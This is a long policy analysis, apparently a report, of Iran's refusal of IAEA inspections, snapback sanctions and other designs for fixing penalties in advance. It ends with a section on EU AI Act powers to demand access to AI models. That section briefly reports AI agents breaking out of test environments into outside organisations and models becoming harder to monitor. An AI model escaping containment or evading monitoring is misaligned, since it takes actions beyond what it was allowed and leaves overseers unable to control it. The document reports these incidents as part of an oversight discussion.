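Inspectors did return that autumn to many of the facilities the strikes had not hit, according to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). So JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) must be mistaken in saying that Agency staff have visited Iran only once since the 2025 strikes.

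On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hitting nuclear facilities. By June a fragile ceasefire was in place, and Iran and the United States had reached a preliminary agreement. Grossi said the agreement required Iran to let inspectors in, but Tehran insisted that its key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. Between the Board's June and September meetings, inspectors did not enter any declared nuclear facility in Iran.

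The only site Iran has opened to inspectors since then is the Bushehr power reactor, which runs on Russian fuel. Inspectors worked there from 12 to 15 September, days after the Board's report, and Grossi said they were there again in late October. He added that Iran had been constructive about delivering equipment to check the used fuel before it goes into a new dry store. Monitoring Bushehr is useful, but the reactor is not the main source of concern about an Iranian bomb.

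They centre on the uranium enriched to 60%. The Agency's last estimate, from before the 2025 strikes, was 440.9 kilograms, which by its own measure is enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriches it further. How much survived is unclear, although the Agency has said it believes more than 200 kilograms is at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

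Inspectors have never seen Iran's newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant just before the first attack. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. The Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

The 2025 finding was about small amounts of uranium that Iran had never declared. By 2026 the larger problem was a stockpile that Iran had declared and inspectors had measured, but that nobody outside Iran could now account for.

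### Is access "materially impossible"?

On 9 September 2026 Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, borrowed a legal phrase when he told the Board that "granting safe access to such facilities is materially impossible" because of the strikes.

International law has two excuses of this kind. Under Article 61 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may end a treaty when the permanent loss or destruction of something indispensable makes it impossible to perform. If the impossibility is temporary, the state may only suspend the treaty. (The convention covers treaties between states, and a safeguards agreement is with an organisation, but the rule for those is the same.)

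The second excuse is force majeure, which covers a particular failure to perform a treaty but leaves the treaty in force. It suits Iran better than the first, since Iran says it is still committed to its safeguards agreement. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the test in 2001. An irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control must make it "materially impossible in the circumstances to perform the obligation". In 1990, arbitrators in a dispute between France and New Zealand held that a state cannot use the excuse because performance has become more difficult or burdensome.

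Iran's plea is good for the bombed plants in the summer of 2025. Iran did not control the bombing, the inspectors had left for their own safety, and no one could have expected a normal inspection of a collapsed tunnel. Both excuses fail when the state brought the situation on itself. The bombing does not seem to count in law as Iran's own doing, because a safeguards breach gives no one a right to drop bombs, though Iran's opponents might argue that Iran brought it on by breaking its agreement.

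The plea of force majeure weakens with time because it holds only while compliance is impossible. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western governments tell the Board that the Agency has made clear there is "no current technical or nuclear safety reason" for keeping inspectors out. That claim covers rubble and radiation but not the risk of another air raid. The United States, one of the four, destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that same week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

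Still, the danger does not make inspections impossible. Grossi told the Security Council in October that his inspectors had been available to return "for many months", so they are prepared to take the risk.

The plea is very weak for everything except the bombed plants. Grossi says Iran has withheld access and information for undamaged facilities as well as damaged ones. Iran did arrange a four-day inspection at Bushehr, although Iran Daily's *US, Israel to blame for war crimes* says that one strike hit a structure 350 metres from the reactor, so the war does not make inspection impossible. The Agency has also asked for information that Iran could put in a letter, such as where the uranium is and how much is left. President Masoud Pezeshkian told an American broadcaster on 24 September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. He made access conditional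 on an agreement, which a government can only do if access is possible.

Iran's better argument is that revealing the location of its uranium would help an enemy bomb it. Lawyers would call this a plea of necessity. Iran would have to show that breaking its obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, and that doing so does not seriously harm the essential interests of others. The peril is real, since Iran has suffered two bombing campaigns in nine months. But Iran would struggle to show that it had no other way, because it abandoned the Cairo procedure without trying it and the Agency has kept offering gradual steps. Other countries also have an essential interest in knowing what has become of enough material for ten bombs. Iran would probably lose this argument too, though more narrowly.

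Paragraph 76(d) of the safeguards template provides for substitute arrangements in such cases, and the Cairo agreement served much the same purpose. A state that can use such a procedure has less need to rely on the general excuses, and less right to do so if it abandons the procedure.

The Western governments overstate the opposite case when they say that safeguards "cannot be suspended under any circumstances", because the law of treaties allows suspension while performance is impossible. In June 2026 the Board said more carefully that Iran could not suspend its agreement "unilaterally". That position is stronger because Iran owes its safeguards duties to the Agency, and the Agency did not attack Iran.

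### Bombing sites that inspectors were watching

Iran nonetheless says the Agency has forfeited Iran's cooperation by failing to condemn the attacks. In a letter to the United Nations, Araghchi (2026) made the same charge against the Board and the Security Council.

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 487, which condemned the attack, called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards system and called on Israel not to repeat it. The Council has passed no comparable resolution about the attacks on Iran, and the United States, as one of the attackers, could veto any such text. In September 2025, Iran proposed to the IAEA's members a ban on attacking nuclear sites. An Iranian official said that Washington rejected the proposal and threatened to cut the Agency's funding if it passed.

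Grossi (2025), in *IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*, told the UN Security Council a week into the first war that the attacks had caused "a sharp degradation in nuclear safety and security". This describes the damage but does not say who was in the wrong, and Iran wants a judgment on that. Nothing in Iran's safeguards agreement makes inspections depend on such a judgment.

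But one can reject Iran's legal argument and still take its complaint seriously. Governments accept inspectors partly because a clean record is supposed to reassure their enemies. Natanz and Fordow were under inspection, and that did not protect them. Iranian officials also suspect that information given to inspectors reached the countries choosing the targets. They have published no conclusive proof, and both plants had been publicly known for years. Even without proof, the suspicion can make governments less willing to share information with inspectors. As far as the Agency knows, the Isfahan plant may have escaped the bombing altogether, and a government that wants to protect such a plant now has a reason to keep its location from inspectors.

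### What the Security Council did with the report

Iran warned two days before the September 2026 vote that it would retaliate if the Board reported it. In 2006 it carried out a similar threat within days by ending its voluntary cooperation. This time it had almost no cooperation left to withdraw, and inspectors were at Bushehr by the weekend.

The Council met the day after the vote. Western members wanted to revive the committee that oversees UN sanctions on Iran, and Russia's ambassador replied that Moscow would not allow sanctions to return "under any circumstances" (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). Russia and China deny that the sanctions ever lawfully came back. On 17 September they vetoed an American draft to restore monitoring of the sanctions, with 11 members voting in favour, two against and two abstaining (Massoud, *Russia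 and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). The General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October but cannot overturn it (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

Grossi addressed the Council on 27 October. Russia and China tried to stop the meeting by voting against its agenda, and failed only because procedural votes cannot be vetoed. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026) gives the vote as 11 to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. UN meeting records show the same division, including the two abstentions, when the Council voted in June on whether to discuss Iran, before the Board had reported anything.

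The report does not seem to have changed any votes on the Security Council. Russia and China had both voted to report Iran in 2006, but in 2026 the Board reported Iran over their objections, and by late November the Council had adopted nothing in response. The report did complete a step that the Statute prescribes, and it leaves the case formally before the Council if Russia or China ever has a reason to reconsider.

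### Where the case stood in late November 2026

Grossi's next report, dated 13 November, was conciliatory. He acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation" and encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News. But he still concluded that the Agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material.

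The same report quotes a letter in which Iran refused to discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* adds that Iran objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran had not said it was leaving the agreement, and it promised to resume full safeguards as soon as "the relevant legal and actual conditions permit it".

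The Board met the following week. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Najafi answered that the four countries were reversing cause and effect and blaming the victim (Press TV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). American forces had struck an Iranian missile site on Qeshm island two days earlier.

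On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the Agency could not demand inspections of sites under threat or attack while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that he also said Iran did not object to readmitting inspectors everywhere, as before the war. His condition is hard to reconcile with the plea that access is materially impossible, because a condemnation by the Agency would not clear a blocked tunnel or stop an air raid.

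## Can the penalty for refusing access be fixed in advance?

Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran could each refuse inspectors and hope that other governments would not agree on a response. Even Resolution 1441 settled in advance only what an Iraqi refusal would be called. Three other designs settle more in advance: the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a standing Security Council resolution that Pierre Goldschmidt drafted after he left the IAEA, and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

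### The 24-day clock

The 2015 deal set a timetable for disputes over places in Iran that Iran had not declared. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal, reproduces it:

1. If the Agency suspects undeclared nuclear work or a breach of the deal at such a place, it tells Iran why and asks for clarification. This step has no deadline.
2. If the answers do not settle the matter, the Agency asks for access in writing, which starts the clock. Iran may propose another way of resolving the concern.
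3. If the two have not reached a satisfactory arrangement after 14 days, the dispute goes to a Joint Commission of the parties to the deal. The Commission has 7 days to advise on what Iran should do, by consensus or by the votes of five of its eight members.
4. Iran then has 3 days to carry out the advice.

The eight members were Iran, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* points out that Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision unless a Western member joined them. That changed when the United States left the deal in 2018. The other four Western members were then one vote short of the five required, so they needed the support of Russia, China or Iran itself.

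The Commission's power was also limited because it could only "advise", as the Carnegie Endowment noted in 2015. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, added that the Commission did not have to advise letting inspectors in. An analysis from INSS, an Israeli security institute, warned that only the Agency could start the process and that any one of the actors involved could derail it.

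Critics also worried that Iran could use the 24 days to remove evidence. That was a risk for some kinds of work, but uranium dust is hard to get rid of. In 2003 Iran spent months altering its centrifuge workshop in Tehran before inspectors took samples, and the samples still contained uranium particles.

Running out the clock did not trigger a penalty by itself. If Iran ignored the Commission, another party had to start a second procedure by complaining that Iran was not carrying out the deal. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* lists the stages: up to 15 days of talks among senior officials, up to 30 days for foreign ministers and an optional advisory board, and 5 days to consider the board's opinion. The Security Council then had 30 days. If every stage ran its full length, sanctions would return 104 days after the Agency first asked for access, and the parties could agree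 to take longer.

The Agency seems never to have started the clock. The obvious occasion was in 2020, when Grossi told the Board, in a statement quoted by Crisis Group, that Iran had denied access to two places for more than four months. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Presses Iran* describes the Agency as basing its requests on the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, which Iran was then applying. On 26 August 2020 Iran agreed to admit the inspectors, but its joint statement with the Agency, published by USIP, an American peace institute, did not specify the dates.

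The Agency had a good reason to avoid the clock. Under the Additional Protocol, it had a legal right to demand access at 24 hours' notice, whereas the clock ended with advice from a committee on which Iran had a vote.

### How snapback reversed the veto

Normally a government that wants sanctions needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto. Under Resolution 2231, any state taking part in the Iran nuclear deal could instead start the process of restoring sanctions by notifying the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". All six of the Council's old resolutions on Iran would then apply again unless it adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep the earlier sanctions lifted.

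A government that opposed sanctions therefore had to win nine votes for a resolution to keep them lifted, and avoid a veto. Britain, France or the United States could each bring the sanctions back alone by vetoing that resolution. Withholding a draft could not prevent this, because the Council's president had to submit one after ten days if nobody else had.

The Council also made some concessions to Iran. The returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts companies had already signed, as long as the work complied with the deal and the resolutions. The complaining state could stop the process by reporting that the issue was resolved. The arrangement would expire on 18 October 2025. The Council recorded Iran's warning that it would treat a return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal, and declared that the deal set no precedent for other states.

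The United States tried first. In August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal, it notified the Council that Iran was in breach. Resolution 2231 names the United States as a participant and does not say that a state can lose that status. But almost all the other Council members replied that a state that had left the deal could not use its procedures. The Council's president declined to act, and the Congressional Research Service (2021) confirms that the Council did not reimpose the sanctions. AFP's *Iran allows UN access to alleged nuclear sites* (2020) reports that this defeat came hours before Iran agreed to open the two disputed sites.

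The American attempt showed that the Council had fixed what would happen after a valid notification without appointing anyone to decide whether a notification was valid.

### The snapback of 2025

Britain, France and Germany waited until the arrangement had almost expired. In July 2025 they offered Iran an extension if it resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to negotiations. Iran did not accept. On 28 August, 51 days before the expiry date, the three countries notified the Council.

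The Council voted on 19 September on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. With only four votes in favour, the draft failed without a veto. Framing the vote this way still decided the outcome, because Russia and China would surely have vetoed an ordinary resolution to impose the same sanctions.

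A week later Russia and China proposed extending the whole arrangement to 18 April 2026. The Russian ambassador said Iran had made serious progress on the three European conditions, and cited the Cairo agreement on inspections. France answered that Iran had still not met "a minimal demand", to explain where its 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were. Sierra Leone objected that the draft contained no concrete, dated steps to restore access. The draft failed by the same vote, four to nine with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

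### Was it valid?

In a letter of 20 October, China, Iran and Russia called the snapback "legally and procedurally flawed", arguing that Britain, France and Germany had stopped performing their own side of the deal and had not exhausted its dispute procedure. On this view, the notification had no effect and Resolution 2231 expired on schedule, which ended the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the letter and the European reply.

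The first complaint has some merit, because in October 2023 the three governments kept some sanctions that the deal scheduled them to lift. The International Court of Justice wrote in its 1971 opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship. But the Europeans said they were responding to Iran's breaches, just as Iran said it was responding to the American withdrawal. If governments lost the right to complain by responding in this way, hardly any participant could have complained by 2025.

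The second complaint concerns the dispute procedure, which the Europeans had started on 14 January 2020. Iran Watch's chart shows that the participants extended the first round of talks on 23 January, and then indefinitely on 4 February. Russia and China can fairly say that the procedure never finished. The deal also expected a complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure. But in Resolution 2231, the Council only "encourages" states to use the deal's own procedures, and the paragraph on snapback requires only a notification by a participant that believes there has been a serious breach.

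The European reading seems better. Under the other reading, a government could prevent snapback by keeping the talks going. The three European governments were also still in the deal, unlike the United States in 2020.

The sanctions did not work properly even though the case for restoring them was right. According to the European letter, the UN Secretariat notified all member states that the sanctions were back in force and restored the list of sanctioned people and companies. But Russia and China later vetoed the draft resolution to restore monitoring of the sanctions. Under the design, no country could veto the return of sanctions, but the later decisions needed to run them were still open to a veto.

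### What the inspectors gained

The snapback made the Council's old demands on Iran legally binding again, including the demand that it give inspectors access to check that it had suspended enrichment. But in February 2026 Iran told the Agency that it considered any measure based on the snapback "null and void".

Grossi's report of 27 February 2026 describes the access Iran gave after the sanctions returned. In October and November 2025, the Agency carried out ten inspections at seven of the 13 facilities that the June bombing had not affected. By late February, inspectors had visited all 13 except a power plant in the early stages of construction. Iran had not let them into any of the eight facilities that the Agency judged the attacks had affected.

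None of that access can be traced to the sanctions themselves. The threat of sanctions may have done more to secure access. Iran signed the Cairo agreement 12 days after the European notification, when renewed inspections were one of the conditions for stopping the process. Iran had other reasons to sign, including the fear of more bombing, so the timing suggests but does not prove that the threat led to the agreement.

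However, the snapback does not seem to have reduced the inspectors' access much at first. Iran kept admitting them to undamaged facilities for weeks afterwards. But the Europeans had used their main threat, and had no comparable one left when Iran kept the damaged sites closed.

### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

The snapback clause applied to one country that had already faced years of sanctions. Goldschmidt proposed a rule for every state, adopted before anyone knew which state would break it, in *IAEA Safeguards: Dealing preventively with non-compliance* (2008), a study for Harvard's Belfer Center and the Carnegie Endowment. He argued that governments violate their agreements partly because they hope at least one permanent member of the UN Security Council will protect them.

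His process has seven stages. The first four already exist and run from the inspectors' report to the Council's response. A "generic" resolution, one that names no country, would add three more.

| Stage | What sets it off | Consequence | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | The Board has reported non-compliance and the Agency asks for wider powers | The state must give the Agency immediate access to places, people, documents and equipment | The Director General reports within 60 days |
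| Six | The Director General cannot report full cooperation | The state must suspend conversion, enrichment and reprocessing, including research | Another report within 60 days |
| Seven | The state still has not complied | All states stop supplying it with military equipment and end military cooperation | The Council decides what to do next in the usual way |

The wider access would come from a "Temporary Complementary Protocol" attached to the resolution. Goldschmidt designed it to close gaps that inspectors had encountered in Iran. For example, the Additional Protocol lets the Agency pick an undeclared place, but according to Goldschmidt, inspectors can at first only take environmental samples there. They are not even allowed to look around, so the Agency asked for an informal "visit" to the military site at Parchin instead.

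Under the temporary protocol, inspectors could photograph such a place, question people there, and record the interviews on their own equipment. The state would have 24 hours to provide access or information, and would have to justify any request to reject an inspector. In January 2007, Iran objected to 38 inspectors it had previously accepted.

Under Goldschmidt's proposal, a finding would first lead to more inspection rather than punishment. He chose an arms embargo for the last stage because it would hurt the government without harming the population. A state that cooperated fully would never reach the sixth stage, and its extra duties would end once the Agency confirmed its declarations and the Board declared the issues resolved.

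A second proposal covers states that try to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, supports a generic Security Council resolution declaring that withdrawal after a finding of non-compliance is a threat to international peace. The Council would have made in advance the determination it needs before it can use its coercive powers. The state would also have to surrender the material and equipment it had received under safeguards. The temporary protocol would remain in force after a withdrawal such as North Korea's, because the duty to admit inspectors would come from the Council.

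### Why the Council has not adopted it

The Council has adopted generic resolutions before. Goldschmidt cites Resolution 1373 of 2001, on terrorism, and Resolution 1540 of 2004, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. Those were easier for the permanent members to accept because none of them was allied with such groups. Goldschmidt's draft would oblige them to act against any state the Board reported, including an ally.

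In September 2009 the Council adopted a much weaker version of the idea. In Resolution 1887 it urged suppliers to require, as a condition of nuclear exports, that safeguards on the exported items continue if the buyer's safeguards agreement ended. It also affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations committed before it withdrew. But it left suppliers free to ignore the advice, and it promised only to "address without delay" any notice of withdrawal. There seems to be no official explanation of why it went no further, but the most likely reason is that the permanent members wanted to keep their freedom to decide each case.

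The draft also has a technical flaw, because it does not suspend the veto. At each new stage it requires the Council to "forthwith adopt a specific resolution", which takes a vote. A permanent member that vetoed the resolution would be breaking an earlier promise, but the state under investigation would still escape the penalty.

In Resolution 2118 of September 2013, on Syria's chemical weapons, the UN Security Council decided in advance that it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if Syria failed to comply or anyone used chemical weapons there. Investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used them. Western governments proposed sanctions in February 2017, but Russia and China vetoed the draft, although both had voted for the 2013 resolution.

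Goldschmidt could fix the flaw by adding a snapback-style rule to the generic resolution, under which the temporary protocol would apply automatically 30 days after a report from the Board unless the Council votes otherwise. That would make the penalty much harder to block, but it would probably also make the resolution even harder to adopt.

### Inspections that go ahead by default

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse.

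The organisation's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members, or 31, vote within 12 hours of receiving the request that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The inspection therefore goes ahead if 11 members do nothing. At the IAEA, by contrast, a state can withhold consent to a special inspection until a majority of the Board votes to demand access.

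The Convention's timetable is also much faster than the Iran deal's. The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours of it. The state may cover equipment or restrict access to sensitive rooms, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

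No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, although governments have had suspicions. When Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, it asked the organisation to analyse samples in Britain but did not demand to inspect a Russian laboratory. The three-quarters rule does not remove the reasons a government may have for holding back. The government may have to reveal how it learned about a site, it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and it may expect a request in return.

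The procedure may still deter cheating, since a government cannot rule out its use. But the deterrent effect is hard to measure, and it presumably weakens a little each time nobody pursues a suspicion.

The Convention makes inspections automatic, but it does not do the same for the penalty for blocking one. If a state ignores the Executive Council's request to correct a breach, the conference of all members may suspend that state's rights and, in grave cases, must bring the matter to the United Nations. Members first used the power of suspension against Syria. In April 2020 the organisation's investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities involved in the attacks, but Syria did not comply.

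On 21 April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia opposed the decision but could not veto it.

The penalty was light and came four years after the attacks. Syria still had to accept inspectors and account for its weapons, but Assad's government never gave a full account before it fell in December 2024. The suspension shows that an inspection body can punish a member over a great power's objections, but it is much weaker evidence that losing voting rights changes what a government does.

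### Would automatic penalties keep states away?

A heavy penalty fixed in advance may deter some governments from joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention is some evidence against this, because it has 193 members despite one of the toughest inspection rules in any treaty. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among the few countries that have not fully joined, and their regional and military concerns would probably have kept them out anyway. But many members may have signed because they expected the rule to go unused, and the Convention's penalties are neither heavy nor automatic.

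Iran's acceptance of snapback in 2015 is better evidence that a state will agree to a harsh penalty. But Iran was already under sanctions, and accepting the clause was one of the conditions for lifting them. A government that has never been under sanctions would be taking on a new risk. Goldschmidt's resolution avoids this problem because the Security Council can bind every UN member without its consent. A state could still leave the underlying treaty, however.

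The objection is therefore right about harsh penalties for states that have little to gain from joining, but it is weaker for states that would gain something valuable, such as trade or relief from an existing penalty.

### Do they punish minor faults?

Opponents also fear that an automatic system would treat a careless laboratory like a hidden weapons programme. Goldschmidt answers that a report to the Council need not bring punishment. After the Board reported Libya in 2004, the United States lifted sanctions on the country, and in January 2008 Libya took a seat on the Security Council. His list of clear cases of non-compliance includes obstructing inspectors, but he would let the Agency judge whether smaller problems, such as delayed access, together justify a special report.

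Snapback had no such gradations. It restored all six resolutions together, whether Iran had closed one building or expelled every inspector. Threatening such a large penalty for a small refusal seems to have made small refusals safer for Iran, because no government that valued the deal would destroy it over two disputed sites. Britain, France and Germany did not use snapback during the access dispute of 2020, or for five years after it. Goldschmidt's stages look better designed in this respect, since a government has less reason to hesitate when the first step is only more inspection.

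However, an automatic penalty can also shift the political bargaining to the earlier vote on whether to find a violation. Goldschmidt believed that under his resolution the Board would have reported Iran in November 2003, because Iran could no longer have avoided a report by offering to suspend enrichment. He noted that Iran had no working centrifuge plant at Natanz at the time. But Britain, France and Germany opposed a finding that year because they feared its consequences. If suspension and an arms embargo had followed automatically, governors who wanted to keep negotiating would have had even more reason to vote against the finding. The Board would also have faced more pressure to spare South Korea a finding.

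### Who has to act?

Each design still depends on a government willing to take the first step. The Agency did not start the 24-day clock, and no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has asked for a challenge inspection. Snapback worked in 2025 because three governments were prepared to use it and accept the blame for ending the deal. The power would have expired if they had waited another 51 days.

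Someone also has to carry out the penalty. A state that sells Iran weapons or buys its oil can treat the sanctions as invalid, and a permanent member of the Security Council that does so can veto any attempt to punish it. Fixing a penalty in advance helps most when it takes little cooperation to carry out, as with the loss of a vote in The Hague. Trade sanctions depend on customs officers and banks in many countries, so Iran can keep trading with countries that refuse to enforce them.

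Penalties fixed in advance can still help. Russia and China could have blocked the 2025 sanctions on Iran in an ordinary vote, but the reversed vote left them to argue that no binding sanctions existed. That position is harder to defend, and even disputed sanctions give cautious banks and shipping companies a reason to avoid Iran.

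## What happens today if an AI developer or a state refuses inspectors?

No international body has a legal right to inspect an AI developer, so a company or government that turned international inspectors away today would break no agreement. Some draft AI treaties would create inspectors and penalties, but they have no legal force. The UN's scientific panel on AI can publish assessments but can't demand to examine a model. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes the question of who can enforce such rules as unsettled.

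The UN Security Council could in theory order AI inspections in a particular country, as it ordered weapons inspections in Iraq, if it found that the country's AI work threatened the peace. But most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and either government could veto the order.

### What the AI institutes do by consent

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers give them access by agreement, sometimes before a model's release, and neither institute has a legal right to demand it. Biometric Update describes the American federal process, which rests on an executive order, as voluntary.

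Since November 2024 these institutes have also worked together in what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises on models. The network has no inspectorate and no authority over companies.

Recent agreements between governments follow the same pattern. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security and promised to regularly share information on emerging risks and how to test for them. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The partnership may help the two countries' institutes improve their tests, but it doesn't let either institute demand access to a model.

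If a developer refuses, the institute can't run its tests and the developer can release the model anyway. The institute could complain publicly, but it might then lose access to the developer's next model. Consent has advantages. Engineers who have agreed to a test are more likely to explain how a system works than engineers acting under a court order, and nobody has to argue for months over jurisdiction. But companies with something to hide are the most likely to refuse.

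### The European Union's power to demand access

The European Union is the main exception. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies anywhere in the world that offer general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, in the EU. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

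The main provisions are *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information by a deadline, and the provider "shall supply" them. If these don't show whether the provider is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk of large-scale harm in the EU, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists. It must first consult a board of EU member states, but it does not need the provider's agreement.

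A request for access must state its reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing, so the company knows the largest fine it could face before it answers. A state that refuses an IAEA special inspection does not know in advance what penalty it could face.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the detailed rules. Evaluators may ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it. They may also ask for as much access as the company's own employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

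These are strong powers, but they apply only to models the Commission already knows about. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions entering an office or a data centre. An official who suspected that a company was secretly training another model would have no obvious right to inspect its sites. The IAEA missed Iraq's enrichment work because of a similar gap.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or take a model off the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious concern, so a company that had blocked the evaluation might argue that there were no grounds for the order.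 Ordering a model's withdrawal does not require such an evaluation. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market temporarily if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

### The fine for refusing

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

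Failure to give access is a separate item in the list of things the Commission can punish. The Commission has to show that the company failed to give access intentionally or negligently, but not that the model is dangerous or that the company broke another rule.

The penalty is not automatic, because the law says the Commission "may" fine the company. Before it does, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to act, counted from the day a continuing refusal ends, so a company can't make the deadline pass by continuing to refuse. But the company could release several new models during the case.

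A penalty that grew every day would put more pressure on a company that kept refusing. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to set the amount, but it only grants the power to fine, so it is unclear whether the Commission can charge a company by the day.

### How the Commission has used these powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that the office sent one set of requests to developers of advanced models, asking about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

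Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that the August request was titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in the Act, a company may lawfully ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems and risks a fine only if it sends a misleading answer. Ignoring the August requests would be unwise, because Article 91 obliges model providers to answer and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that all the companies replied, so nobody has tested this.

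The Commission has since turned to two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests in the summer, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a news report that both companies first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

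On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

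By late November there was no public sign that the Commission had demanded access to a model under Article 92 or fined anyone under Article 101. It may be preparing to demand access, since etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test models itself. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three campaign groups urge the EU to use all its powers and complain that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations.

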